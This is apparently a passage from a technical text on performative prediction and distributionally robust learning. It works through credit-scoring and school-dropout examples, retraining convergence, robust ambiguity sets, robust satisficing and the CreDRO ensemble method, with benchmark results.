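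In the paper's model, the institution publishes a classifier $f$ that returns 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with input $x$ can change it to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$, and chooses the best response

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\{f(x')-c(x,x')\}.$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more to an applicant than rejection. A rejected applicant therefore switches to the accepted input with the lowest cost of switching if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise keeps their original input. The institution tries to classify applicants correctly according to their original inputs.

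Suppose applicants with credit scores above 50 are creditworthy, a loan is worth 2 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 0.1. Applicants will then pay for any increase of less than 20 points that gets them a loan. If the bank sets its cut-off at 50, everyone who started above 30 gets a loan. If it sets the cut-off at 70, exactly those who started above 50 get one, and the bank makes no mistakes. But a creditworthy applicant with a score of 55 has to spend 1.5 to reach 70, only because applicants who aren't creditworthy would raise their scores too.

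Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable, meaning that $c(x,x')=\max\{0,c_2(x')-c_1(x)\}$ for some functions $c_1$ and $c_2$, as with the cost of buying books. For general cost functions, even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function that roughly reflected the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

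The best-response formula assumes that everyone knows the classifier and calculates perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write that this assumption implies sudden jumps in behaviour that real populations often don't show, and that it favours rules that, like the cut-off of 70, put a heavy burden on qualified applicants. If some people who score between 50 and 70 don't know they need to raise their scores, the bank turns away creditworthy customers.

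Perdomo and colleagues use a smoother response in a credit simulator that later papers have adopted. A logistic regression predicts default from a weighted sum $\theta\cdot x$, and applicants want this sum to be low. Changing the file costs $\lVert x'-x\rVert^2/(2\varepsilon)$. Setting the derivative of the applicant's total cost to zero gives

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\theta.$$

Applicants therefore change an input in proportion to its weight in the model. The formula applies only to inputs that people can manipulate, such as the number of open credit lines, and the simulator leaves age unchanged. The simulator also leaves each applicant's outcome unchanged, so a person who would have defaulted still defaults even though their application looks better.

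### Predictions that change outcomes

A prediction can also change the outcome without changing the applicant's file. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that the bank might deal with this by making its prediction depend on the interest rate. They think strategic changes to files are harder to fix.

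In schools, the effect is often intentional. Some US districts predict which students will not graduate so they can help them. Suppose a model correctly puts a group's dropout risk at 30%, and extra teaching then cuts the rate to 15%. The model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two, although its estimate was correct for what would have happened without the extra teaching. Unlike the bank's self-fulfilling prediction, this one is self-negating.

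Both examples are conditional shifts, because $P(Y\mid X)$ changes while the distribution of files can stay the same. Strategic behaviour changes the distribution of files and usually $P(Y\mid X)$ too, since a given file may now belong to someone who altered it.

*Performative Power* (2022) measures a platform's influence as the largest average change it could cause in its users' data with a given set of actions. For search advertising, the paper uses a 2015 observational study in which Narayanan and Kalyanam estimated how an advertisement's position affects clicks. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233. If a model puts an advertisement first because it predicts many clicks, the position itself will produce some of them. A later model trained on those clicks will overrate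 the advertisement unless it allows for position.

An observational study can mistake the appeal of the advertisements in the top slot for an effect of the slot itself. To avoid this, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that randomly rearranges search results. They used tens of thousands of clicks to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic by reordering its results.

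### Stable models and optimal models

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate $\theta$ for all borrowers with identical credit files, and charges them more interest when $\theta$ is higher. Higher interest makes default more likely, so the actual default rate is $0.2+0.5\theta$. Let $Y$ be 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and let the loss be the squared error $(Y-\theta)^2$.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

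$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

With squared error, the best prediction on fixed data is the mean. The stable prediction therefore solves $\theta=0.2+0.5\theta$, which gives 0.4. When the bank predicts that 40% will default, 40% do, so fitting the prediction to the resulting data gives 0.4 again.

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. When a share $p$ of borrowers default, the average loss is $p-2p\theta+\theta^2$, and substituting $p=0.2+0.5\theta$ gives

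$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=0.2+0.1\theta.$$

The optimal prediction is therefore 0. It underestimates the default rate, since 20% of borrowers still default, but its risk is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the stable prediction. The lower default rate makes outcomes less variable, which reduces the risk by more than the error in the estimate adds.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the data as they are, from steering, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. Steering helped the borrowers in this example, but it can also hurt them. If the default rate were $0.4+0.5\theta$, the performative risk would be $0.4-0.3\theta$, and the optimal prediction would be 1. Moving from the stable prediction of 0.8 to the optimal one would lower the risk from 0.16 to 0.10 but raise the default rate from 80% to 90%. Squared error measures only how close the predictions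 are to the outcomes, so a bank that wants to avoid defaults has to include their cost in the loss.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking stability requires only data from the current model, whereas checking optimality requires comparing that model with every other model, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

### Does retraining settle down?

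The usual response to distribution shift is to retrain repeatedly, each time fitting the best model to the data that the current one produced and then deploying it. Suppose the bank starts with a prediction of 0 and the default rate is again $0.2+0.5\theta$. Retraining gives predictions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on, halving the distance to the stable prediction of 0.4 each time.

If the outcome's mean is instead $0.2+1.5\theta$, the predictions are 0.2, 0.5, 0.95 and 1.625, and they keep growing. This could happen with an outcome that has no upper limit, such as the size of a loss. A default rate can't exceed 1, so the bank would end up correctly predicting that everyone will default.

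The 2020 theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition for convergence. It uses three numbers:

- The map's sensitivity is $\varepsilon$ if the 1-Wasserstein distance between $\mathcal D(\theta)$ and $\mathcal D(\theta')$ is never more than $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$.
- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in $\theta$, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction.
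- The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit that a case moves, and likewise for each unit that $\theta$ moves.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and after $k$ rounds of retraining

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\le\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^k\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert.$$

For the proof, let $G(\theta)$ be the best model for the data from $\theta$, and suppose it is not on the boundary of the permitted models. At $G(\theta')$, the average gradient under $\mathcal D(\theta')$ is zero. Switching to the data from $\theta$ changes this gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$. By strong convexity, a point with a gradient of size $g$ is at most $g/\gamma$ from the minimum. Hence

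$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert,$$

so each round shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least the factor $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2. If the outcome's mean is $0.2+a\theta$ and the rest of its distribution doesn't change, the sensitivity is the absolute value of $a$. The condition therefore holds for $a=0.5$ and fails for $a=1.5$.

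Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is $Y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and deploying $\theta$ makes every outcome $Y$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. After any positive $\theta$ the outcomes are positive, so retraining picks −1. The outcomes then become negative, so retraining picks 1, and it keeps alternating however small $\varepsilon$ is. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so it is convex but not strongly convex. Adding a penalty of $c\theta^2/2$ makes retraining converge if $c>\varepsilon$.

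A map with a jump may have no stable model. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Oskar Morgenstern raised this kind of problem for economics in 1928, arguing that forecasts were impossible because publishing them would change the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that some forecast will come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, both between 0 and 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

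A stable model isn't necessarily good, but Perdomo and colleagues limit how far it can be from an optimal one. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit that a case moves, then

$$\lVert\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

For the default rate $0.2+0.5\theta$, this limit is 1, which is uninformative because all predictions lie between 0 and 1. For the rate $0.2+0.05\theta$, the limit is 0.1, and the actual distance is about 0.016. Retraining is thus a reasonable way to look for a good model when predictions have little effect on outcomes.

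Each round of retraining exposes real people to another imperfect model, so fewer rounds are better. Collecting more data between deployments reduces the number of rounds but takes more data in total. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) reuse data from earlier rounds. They prove that this reaches a stable model for a broader class of problems, and it converged faster in their experiments.

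### One set for all models

A cautious lender might put every possible response into a single ambiguity set $\mathcal U$. If $\mathcal U$ contains $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for every model, then the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)\le\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}R_Q(\theta).$$

This approach penalizes each model for how people react to the other models. Suppose a bank can use a model that counts open accounts or one that rewards account activity. If it deploys the activity model, borrowers open extra accounts and move money between them, which would also make the account-counting model's predictions less accurate. The table gives both models' error rates on the data that would follow each deployment.

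| | After deploying the account model | After deploying the activity model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account model | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Activity model | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The account model has a performative risk of 0.22 and the activity model 0.28. With a fixed set that contains both distributions, their worst-case risks are 0.35 and 0.28, so the lender picks the activity model. The 0.28 is a valid guarantee, but the lender has rejected the account model, which has the lower performative risk, because of data that would appear only if the lender deployed the activity model.

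### A separate ball around each model's data

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, avoid this by giving each model its own set. They start from a nominal map $\mathcal D$, which is the learner's best guess at how people will respond, and allow every map $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ that satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal D(\theta)\big)\le\rho\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

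A model's robust performative risk, $\mathrm{DRPR}(\theta)$, is its highest risk under any of these maps. If the true map is among them, each model's $\mathrm{DRPR}(\theta)$ is at least as high as its true performative risk. For this bound to hold for the final deployed model, only that model's true distribution has to lie in its ball.

With $\theta$ fixed, this is an ordinary divergence ball, so the Kullback–Leibler dual applies with $\mathcal D(\theta)$ at the centre:

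$$\mathrm{DRPR}(\theta)=\inf_{\mu>0}\Big\{\mu\rho+\mu\ln\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell(Z;\theta)/\mu}\big]\Big\}.$$

The algorithm alternates between holding $\mu$ fixed while looking for the model with the lowest average of $e^{\ell/\mu}$ on the data its deployment produces, and holding the model fixed while searching for the best $\mu$. The model step is an ordinary performative problem with a steeper loss, so existing methods can solve it. A user can also choose $\mu$ directly instead of a radius, which leaves only the model step.

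Xue and Sun's toy example has a loss of $\theta Z$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1. Here $\theta$ could represent an investor's holding in an asset whose price will fall by $Z$, with a negative $\theta$ being a bet against the asset. $Z$ is normally distributed with mean $1+\theta$ and standard deviation 1, so the investor's trades move the price unfavourably. The nominal risk is then $\theta^2+\theta$, which has a minimum of −0.25 (a profit) at $\theta=-0.5$.

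For a normal distribution, the dual becomes

$$\mathrm{DRPR}(\theta)=\theta^2+\theta+\inf_{\mu>0}\Big\{\frac{\theta^2}{2\mu}+\mu\rho\Big\}=\theta^2+\theta+\sqrt{2\rho}\,|\theta|.$$

With a radius of 0.02, the last term is $0.2|\theta|$, so for negative $\theta$ the robust risk is $\theta^2+0.8\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=-0.4$. The robust investor bets slightly less because the price may fall by 0.2 less than the nominal map predicts.

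| Choice of $\theta$ | Risk if the nominal map is right | Worst-case risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 (nominal optimum) | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| −0.4 (robust optimum) | −0.24 | −0.16 |

The protection improves performance by 0.01 in the worst case and worsens it by 0.01 if the nominal map is right. Xue and Sun write the mean as $a_1\theta+a_0$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1. For the radii they consider, the benefit is never more than $a_1$. They suggest that the benefit can become arbitrarily large as $a_1$ approaches zero, but that would require values of $\theta$ outside this range.

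### How close is the robust choice to the true optimum?

A model's excess risk is the amount by which its true performative risk exceeds the lowest one possible. For losses between 0 and $B$, Xue and Sun bound the excess risk of the nominal optimum by

$$\sqrt2\,B\,\sup_{\theta}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal D_{\mathrm{true}}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal D(\theta)\big)}.$$

The supremum covers every model, so a nominal map that is badly wrong about a single model can make the bound useless.

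The robust optimum has a bound that depends on fewer models. Let $\theta^*$ be the true optimum, and suppose the true distribution for the robust optimum lies in its ball. The true risk of the robust optimum is then at most its robust risk, which is at most $\mathrm{DRPR}(\theta^*)$. Its excess risk is therefore at most

$$\big[\mathrm{DRPR}(\theta^*)-\mathrm{PR}(\theta^*)\big]+\big[\mathrm{PR}(\theta^*)-\mathrm{PR}_{\mathrm{true}}(\theta^*)\big].$$

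For a small radius, the first bracket is about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. The second is how much the nominal map overstates the risk of the true optimum. Xue and Sun's published bound is smaller, $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation, because their proof treats the second bracket as zero and drops a factor of $\sqrt2$ that appears in their toy example.

The correction removes much of the robust bound's apparent advantage. Suppose the loss is zero-one, the divergence is at most 0.02 for every model, and the true optimum has an error rate of about 0.23. The bound for the nominal optimum is then 0.20, and the corrected bound for the robust optimum is about 0.17. The robust bound is more useful when the nominal map is accurate for good models and inaccurate for models that nobody would deploy.

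### Experiments with a wrong map

Xue and Sun first used the credit simulator, with three inputs that applicants could change and six that they couldn't. The nominal map assumed a response strength $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, but the true strength could lie anywhere in a range around that value. As the radius grew, the risk varied less with the true strength. The robust model had more potential to improve on the nominal optimum's worst-case risk when the range was wide. Xue and Sun also measured the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates among defaulters and repayers. On this measure, the robust model with a radius of 0.04 beat the nominal optimum at every true strength from 0 to 1.

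The response formula suggests why caution helps. If the learner assumes a strength of 0.5 and the true strength is $\varepsilon$, the predicted inputs are wrong by $(\varepsilon-0.5)\theta$. Smaller weights on the inputs applicants can change reduce this error, so the same mistake about the strength does less harm.

In the second experiment, the nominal map came from three earlier deployments, which showed how applicants responded to the weights on only two of the nine inputs. The learner treated the other seven inputs as fixed. The nominal optimum did better when they were fixed, but when applicants could change them in either direction, the robust method did better in the worst case at moderate and high levels of error.

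The third experiment used artificial data with a majority group and a minority group, and no single linear rule could classify both well. The learner knew only the map for the whole population. Increasing robustness narrowed the gap in risk between the groups but raised the overall risk. A small sample that recorded group membership was enough to choose a setting at which the minority's risk was at most about 25% above the majority's.

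Xue and Sun suggest choosing the radius by listing some plausible true maps and finding the smallest radius at which each map's distribution for the resulting robust model lies within that model's ball. The result depends on the list. With the credit data, the KL divergence is also generally infinite if the nominal and true maps move a finite sample of files by different amounts, because the two sets of moved files have no points in common. Xue and Sun therefore treat the applicants' features as normally distributed, which gives a finite but approximate value.

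### Moving the files as well

A transport ball can contain files that the nominal map missed. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, centre such a ball on the data collected after each deployment. They look for a robust stable model, which has the lowest worst-case risk over the ball around the data collected after its own deployment. This doesn't require a nominal map, because the learner only has to respond to data it has already seen.

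In each round, the learner deploys a model and collects a sample. As in Sinha and colleagues' method, it then moves each case to the point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty for the movement. It retrains on the moved cases and deploys the result. The penalty can vary with the model, so the size of the ball can too.

The convergence condition is like Perdomo's but stricter. Take squared error with a sensitivity of 0.5, and let the adversary change only the outcome, at a price of $\lambda$ times the squared distance. The theorem then guarantees that the distance to the stable model shrinks by the factor

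$$\frac{0.5\lambda+1}{\lambda-1}$$

in each round. This is below 1 only if $\lambda$ is above 4. As the price rises and the protection weakens, the factor falls towards 0.5, its value for ordinary retraining. A learner who wants more protection thus has a weaker guarantee that retraining will settle down.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the same credit data, with three inputs that applicants could change. Retraining converged within 20 rounds at response strengths of up to 100, and within two or three rounds at strengths of 1 and 10. A version that saves computation by taking one gradient step per round converged more slowly and began to oscillate at a strength of 100.

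They also trained models on perturbed data and compared their accuracy before and after applicants responded. After deployment, ordinary training was the most accurate if applicants didn't respond at all, but both the transport method and a KL version were consistently more accurate if they did. The transport method's accuracy even rose as the response grew stronger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model pushing applicants into positions where they are easier to separate. But under the response formula every applicant's file moves by the same amount, so defaulters and repayers are exactly as hard to separate with a straight line as before. The improvement must have another cause, perhaps that the shift moved applicants to a better position relative to the model's fixed cut-off.

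### Learning the map from deployments

Finding a performatively optimal model requires knowing how people would respond to models that haven't been deployed, but each deployment shows only how they respond to that model. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) observes that most work on strategic classification assumes the learner knows exactly how users would respond, usually through their cost function. The paper instead studies a learner who doesn't know the costs and can deploy only once.

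A limit on the map's sensitivity allows one observation to say something about other models. If the bank has deployed $\theta_t$, the distribution for another model $\theta'$ lies in a transport ball of radius $\varepsilon\lVert\theta'-\theta_t\rVert$ around the observed data. After several deployments, the bank can use whichever gives the lowest bound:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta')\le\min_t\Big\{R_{\mathcal D(\theta_t)}(\theta')+L\varepsilon\lVert\theta'-\theta_t\rVert\Big\}.$$

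Xue and Sun use the same radius for every model, but here the set is small for models close to ones the bank has tried and larger for models further away.

Suppose the bank has predicted a default rate of 0, observed that 20% default, and knows that the sensitivity is at most 0.5. A prediction of 1 could raise the default rate to at most 70%, so its average squared error would be at least 0.30. That is worse than the current prediction's error of 0.20, so the bank can reject a prediction of 1 without trying it on anyone. The same reasoning rules out every prediction above about 0.45. The bank can't rule out a prediction of 0.2, because its error could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.22.

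Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such bounds to decide what to deploy next. Its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of parameters grows. In the worst case with ten parameters, the bound on the average excess risk after $T$ deployments shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/12}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 4,096 times as many deployments, which is impractical for a bank.

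Assuming a simple form for the map can reduce the number of deployments needed. In a location model, for example, deploying $\theta$ shifts every case by $A\theta$, where $A$ is an unknown matrix. With nine parameters, ten suitably varied deployments determine $A$, apart from sampling error. Fewer deployments leave some directions unknown, as in Xue and Sun's second experiment. If the assumed form is wrong, more data won't remove the resulting error. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Lin and Zrnic showing that a slightly wrong model can still do better than an unrestricted search when data are scarce.

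If predictions affect only outcomes, the learner can find out more from a single deployment, because different people receive different predictions. The learner can treat the prediction as another input and estimate how $Y$ depends on both $X$ and the prediction. This may fail if the prediction is a fixed, continuous function of $X$. Suppose the predicted risk is always half of an applicant's debt ratio, and the default rate rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in that ratio. The debt ratio might have an effect of 0.4 and the prediction none, or the effects might be 0.1 for the debt ratio and 0.6 for the prediction. Both explanations fit the data equally well, because $0.1+0.6/2=0.4$.

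Randomising the predictions slightly would separate the two effects, and using predictions with only a few possible values can also do so. For example, if a school flags every student whose risk score is above a cut-off, students just above and just below it should be similar apart from the flag, so a difference in their graduation rates would suggest that the flag had an effect.

Such comparisons need a record of what people were told and, ideally, of what happened next. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used more than 40 features to give schools a dropout-risk score for every student in grades 6 to 9 (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data to study the system's effect on graduation. But the state didn't tell schools how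 to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded the help students received. So even a reliable estimate of the scores' effect wouldn't show what the schools had done to cause it, or whether a new model would lead them to do the same.

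## Choosing the set, and how robust methods perform

With a chi-square ball around the old loans, the lender picks Model 1 if the radius is below about 0.009 and Model 2 if it is larger. The lender has to supply the radius, and the right value depends on what the radius is for.

### Sampling error and real shift

One purpose of a radius is to cover sampling error. The three groups' shares among 10,000 old loans differ slightly from their shares in the population those loans came from. By the standard chi-square approximation, the divergence between the two is below 0.0006 with 95% probability. At that radius, Model 1's worst-case risk is 0.235, and the lender still picks it. A radius for this purpose should shrink as data accumulate, because sampling error shrinks too. With a million loans, a radius of 0.000006 is enough.

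The other purpose is to cover a real change in the population. Doubling the third group's share produces a divergence of 0.117, about 200 times the radius needed for sampling error. Collecting more old loans doesn't reduce this divergence. With a ball that includes this change, Model 1's worst-case risk is about 0.30, so the lender picks Model 2.

Much of the theory of DRO concerns only sampling error. As Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out, most existing guarantees need the radius to go to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a protection against overfitting. For a transport ball, covering sampling error can itself take a large radius. With $d>2$ inputs, the required radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, so with ten inputs a hundred times as many loans reduces it by just 37%. (For linear models, a radius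 proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough.)

### Inside and outside the set

If the deployment distribution $Q$ belongs to the ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, then

$$R_Q(h)\le\sup_{Q'\in\mathcal U}R_{Q'}(h).$$

This limits the robust model's risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the robust model beats the ERM model under $Q$. If $Q$ lies outside the set, the inequality doesn't limit the risk. Model 2 has a risk of 0.25 under every mix of the three groups. If a recession raised its error rate to 0.35 in every group, its risk would be 0.35, however wide a range of mixes the lender had allowed for.

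A further assumption can extend the guarantee to distributions outside the set, with a bound that weakens gradually with distance. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit that a case moves, and a distribution $Q$ is at distance $D$ from the centre of a transport ball of radius $r<D$. Mixing $Q$ into the centre with weight $r/D$ gives a distribution inside the ball that is at most $D-r$ away from $Q$. The risk under $Q$ can therefore exceed the worst-case risk over the ball by at most $L(D-r)$.

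Li and colleagues use this kind of argument to bound how far the DRO decision falls short of the best decision for $Q$. Leaving out sampling error and a term that is the same for ERM, their bound is

$$L\max(D-r,0)+\Big[\sup_{Q'\in\mathcal U}R_{Q'}(h_P)-R_P(h_P)\Big],$$

where $h_P$ is the best decision for the training distribution. A larger radius reduces the first term and increases the second. At $r=0$ the bound is $LD$, the same as for ERM. The second term is at most $Lr$, so up to $r=D$ the bound for DRO is never worse than the one for ERM. It is better only if $h_P$ is less sensitive to movement than the limit $L$ allows.

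### Ways to choose the size

A lender can set the radius from past shifts, for example by calculating the divergence between the groups' shares in successive years and using the largest value. By the same reasoning as for a new hospital, the next change has a 1/10 chance of being larger than all nine past ones, and lowering that chance to 5% takes 19 past changes. A coming recession would be a good reason to doubt that the next change will resemble the past ones. The measurement also works better for a few groups than for whole files, because the transport distance between two samples with many inputs can be mostly sampling error.

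A bank with four regions can instead train on three of them at several radii, test on the fourth, and repeat this for each region. The bank then picks the radius with the best test results, whether or not the ball contains the held-out region. But this gives only four tests, and they are a good guide only if next year's applicants differ from past ones in much the same way as the regions differ from each other.

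A small labelled sample from the new population is more direct evidence. Suppose the risks after the change are 0.30 for Model 1 and 0.25 for Model 2, and that for 30% of applicants exactly one of the two models is wrong. The lender then needs about 320 labelled new loans to have a 95% chance of picking Model 2. Liu and colleagues tested the value of such data for income models trained in California and used in Puerto Rico. They first chose each method's settings on Californian data, using average accuracy, the worst group's accuracy, or the smallest gap between groups. They found no significant difference between these rules. Choosing the settings by accuracy on Puerto Rican data substantially improved both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles.

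Expert bounds are available before any new data arrive and can express a direction, such as "the third group may grow but won't shrink", which a single radius can't. Small changes in such bounds could change the lender's choice, but working out beforehand where it changes reduces this problem. If applicants move only from the first group to the third, the experts just need to judge whether the third group's share will pass 12.9%.

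*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses the training data to choose the radius of the credal set of label probabilities separately for each new case. Each training case counts as evidence to the extent that it resembles the new one, and the radius is inversely proportional to the total evidence. Suppose 10% of similar past applicants defaulted, and the set contains every default probability that makes their outcomes at least a tenth as likely as a probability of 10% does. If the evidence is equivalent to 100 applicants, the set runs from about 5% to 18%. If it is equivalent to five, the set runs from almost zero to 55%. The method therefore gives wider ranges for unfamiliar applicants, which helps under covariate shift. It would still give a narrow range for a familiar kind of applicant who has begun to repay differently.

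### Robust satisficing

A manager may find it easier to name an acceptable loss than a radius. Robust satisficing starts from such a number, $\tau$, and picks the decision with the smallest $k$ for which

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\tau\le k\,W(Q,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q,$$

where $\hat P$ is the training sample and $W$ the 1-Wasserstein distance. The fragility-aware classifier described earlier uses the same idea with the KL divergence. No distribution is excluded, but the permitted loss rises with distance from the training data.

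Li and colleagues give an example in which robust satisficing and DRO lead to different decisions. The loss is $|1-xz|$, where $x$ is a decision between 0 and 1, and $z$ was always 1 in the training data. ERM gives $x=1$. So does DRO with any radius $r$ below 1, because the worst-case loss is $1-x(1-r)$, which is lowest at $x=1$. Robust satisficing with a tolerated loss of 0.6 gives $x=0.4$. If $z$ later becomes 3, the loss is 2 for ERM and DRO, and 0.2 for robust satisficing. If $z$ stays at 1, the losses are 0 and 0.6.

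For a more general comparison, Li and colleagues give DRO and robust satisficing the same partial information about the shift. In the first case, the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. The DRO radius equals that size, and $\tau$ equals the ERM decision's worst-case loss over the same ball. The penalties for caution are then equal, apart from sampling error. This case favours DRO because the ball contains the deployment distribution, which leaves DRO with no term for the shift, while robust satisficing still has a term of $k$ times the distance.

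In the second case, the user knows the direction and has to guess the size. The radius is the distance to the guessed distribution, and $\tau$ is the ERM decision's loss under it. Robust satisficing has the better bound if the guess is far enough below the truth, specifically if

$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\le1-\frac kL.$$

If $k$ is $0.4L$, for example, the guessed distance must be at most 60% of the true one. Uncertainty about the size is therefore not enough to favour robust satisficing. If the guess is correct or too large, the bounds don't show which method is better. The comparison also puts DRO at a disadvantage, since its ball includes shifts in every direction even though the user knows which direction to expect.

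These results compare upper bounds, so the actual losses could rank differently. Li and colleagues therefore simulated a vendor of two products, where running out of the second product costs more. When the vendor knew only the size of the shift, DRO did better overall than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM. When the vendor knew that demand would rise mainly for the second product but greatly underestimated the rise, both robust methods could beat ERM, and robust satisficing could be the best. If demand instead rose mainly for the first product, a large guess made both methods worse than ERM, because the vendor stocked up on the wrong product.

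In a second test, ten shops ordered stock before demand rose. When the guess was far too low, robust satisficing cost less than DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO ordered far too much if stock was cheap, but could do better than robust satisficing if stock was expensive. All these tests concern inventory, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

### CreDRO: several degrees of shift at once

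A developer can train a model for each of several degrees of shift, rather than choosing one, and see where the models disagree. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this called CreDRO. Each network learns from only the highest-loss cases in each training batch, which approximates minimising CVaR. With five networks and batches of 128 pictures, the networks use the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 highest-loss pictures. The fifth network uses the whole batch, so its training is ordinary ERM.

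For a new picture, each class gets a range from the lowest to the highest probability that any network gives it. The credal set contains all class probabilities within these ranges. CreDRO measures uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If the networks' estimates of a default risk range from 5% to 20%, the difference is 0.30, and if they range from 5% to 8%, it is 0.08. A range from 40% to 60% gives a difference of only 0.02, although it is wider than both, because all the distributions in it have nearly the same entropy. Wang and colleagues mention evidence that the width of the range is a better measure when there are only two classes.

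They tested whether this uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 pictures, the kind used in training, from pictures in other collections. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a random outside picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 picture. Each method used 20 networks. The "credal wrapper" applies the same kind of ranges to an ordinary ensemble, whose members differ only in their random starting points.

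| Outside pictures | Ordinary ensemble | Credal wrapper | CreDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places365 | 90.0 | 91.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 92.5 |

CreDRO did best, but using ranges without robust training gave more than half of its gain over the ordinary ensemble. On the house numbers in SVHN, CreDRO scored 97.4 and the ordinary ensemble 94.8. Averaging CreDRO's networks also gave slightly more accurate predictions on CIFAR-10 itself (96.4% against 95.7%).

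The assumed degree of shift hardly mattered. With five networks, training the one meant for the largest shift on the hardest 90% of each batch instead of the hardest 50% changed the scores by at most half a point. Wang and colleagues attribute this stability to the mixture of degrees within the ensemble. However, training every network on at least 90% of the cases amounts to assuming almost no shift, so the result may also mean that a slight emphasis on hard cases is enough. The emphasis does have to be on hard cases, since giving extra weight to random ones worked less well.

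A more realistic test used tissue images from Camelyon17. The networks trained on images from three hospitals and classified images from two others, which used different scanners. Accuracy rose as CreDRO set aside the images with the most uncertain predictions, and its overall results were better than the ordinary ensemble's. With an earlier credal method, which assumes the same degree of shift for every network, accuracy fell as more images were set aside.

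### Two benchmarks on tables of data

Liu and colleagues also used WhyShift, the collection of census and traffic data in which conditional shift caused most of the large losses, to compare 22 methods on seven pairs of training and deployment data. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations. For each method and pair, they tried 200 configurations and selected the one that was most accurate on held-out *training* data. The robust methods were CVaR, chi-square DRO, the outlier-trimming versions of both, and Group DRO.

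The DRO methods were competitive on three pairs (taxi rides in Bogotá, changes of address in Hawaii, and the artificial change in age) and did worse on the others. Tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, were competitive on six of the seven. They seem to have done well because they fitted the training distribution better, since they lost no less accuracy than other methods between training and deployment. Methods designed for unbalanced data or for fairness did about as well as XGBoost, the tree ensemble they built on.

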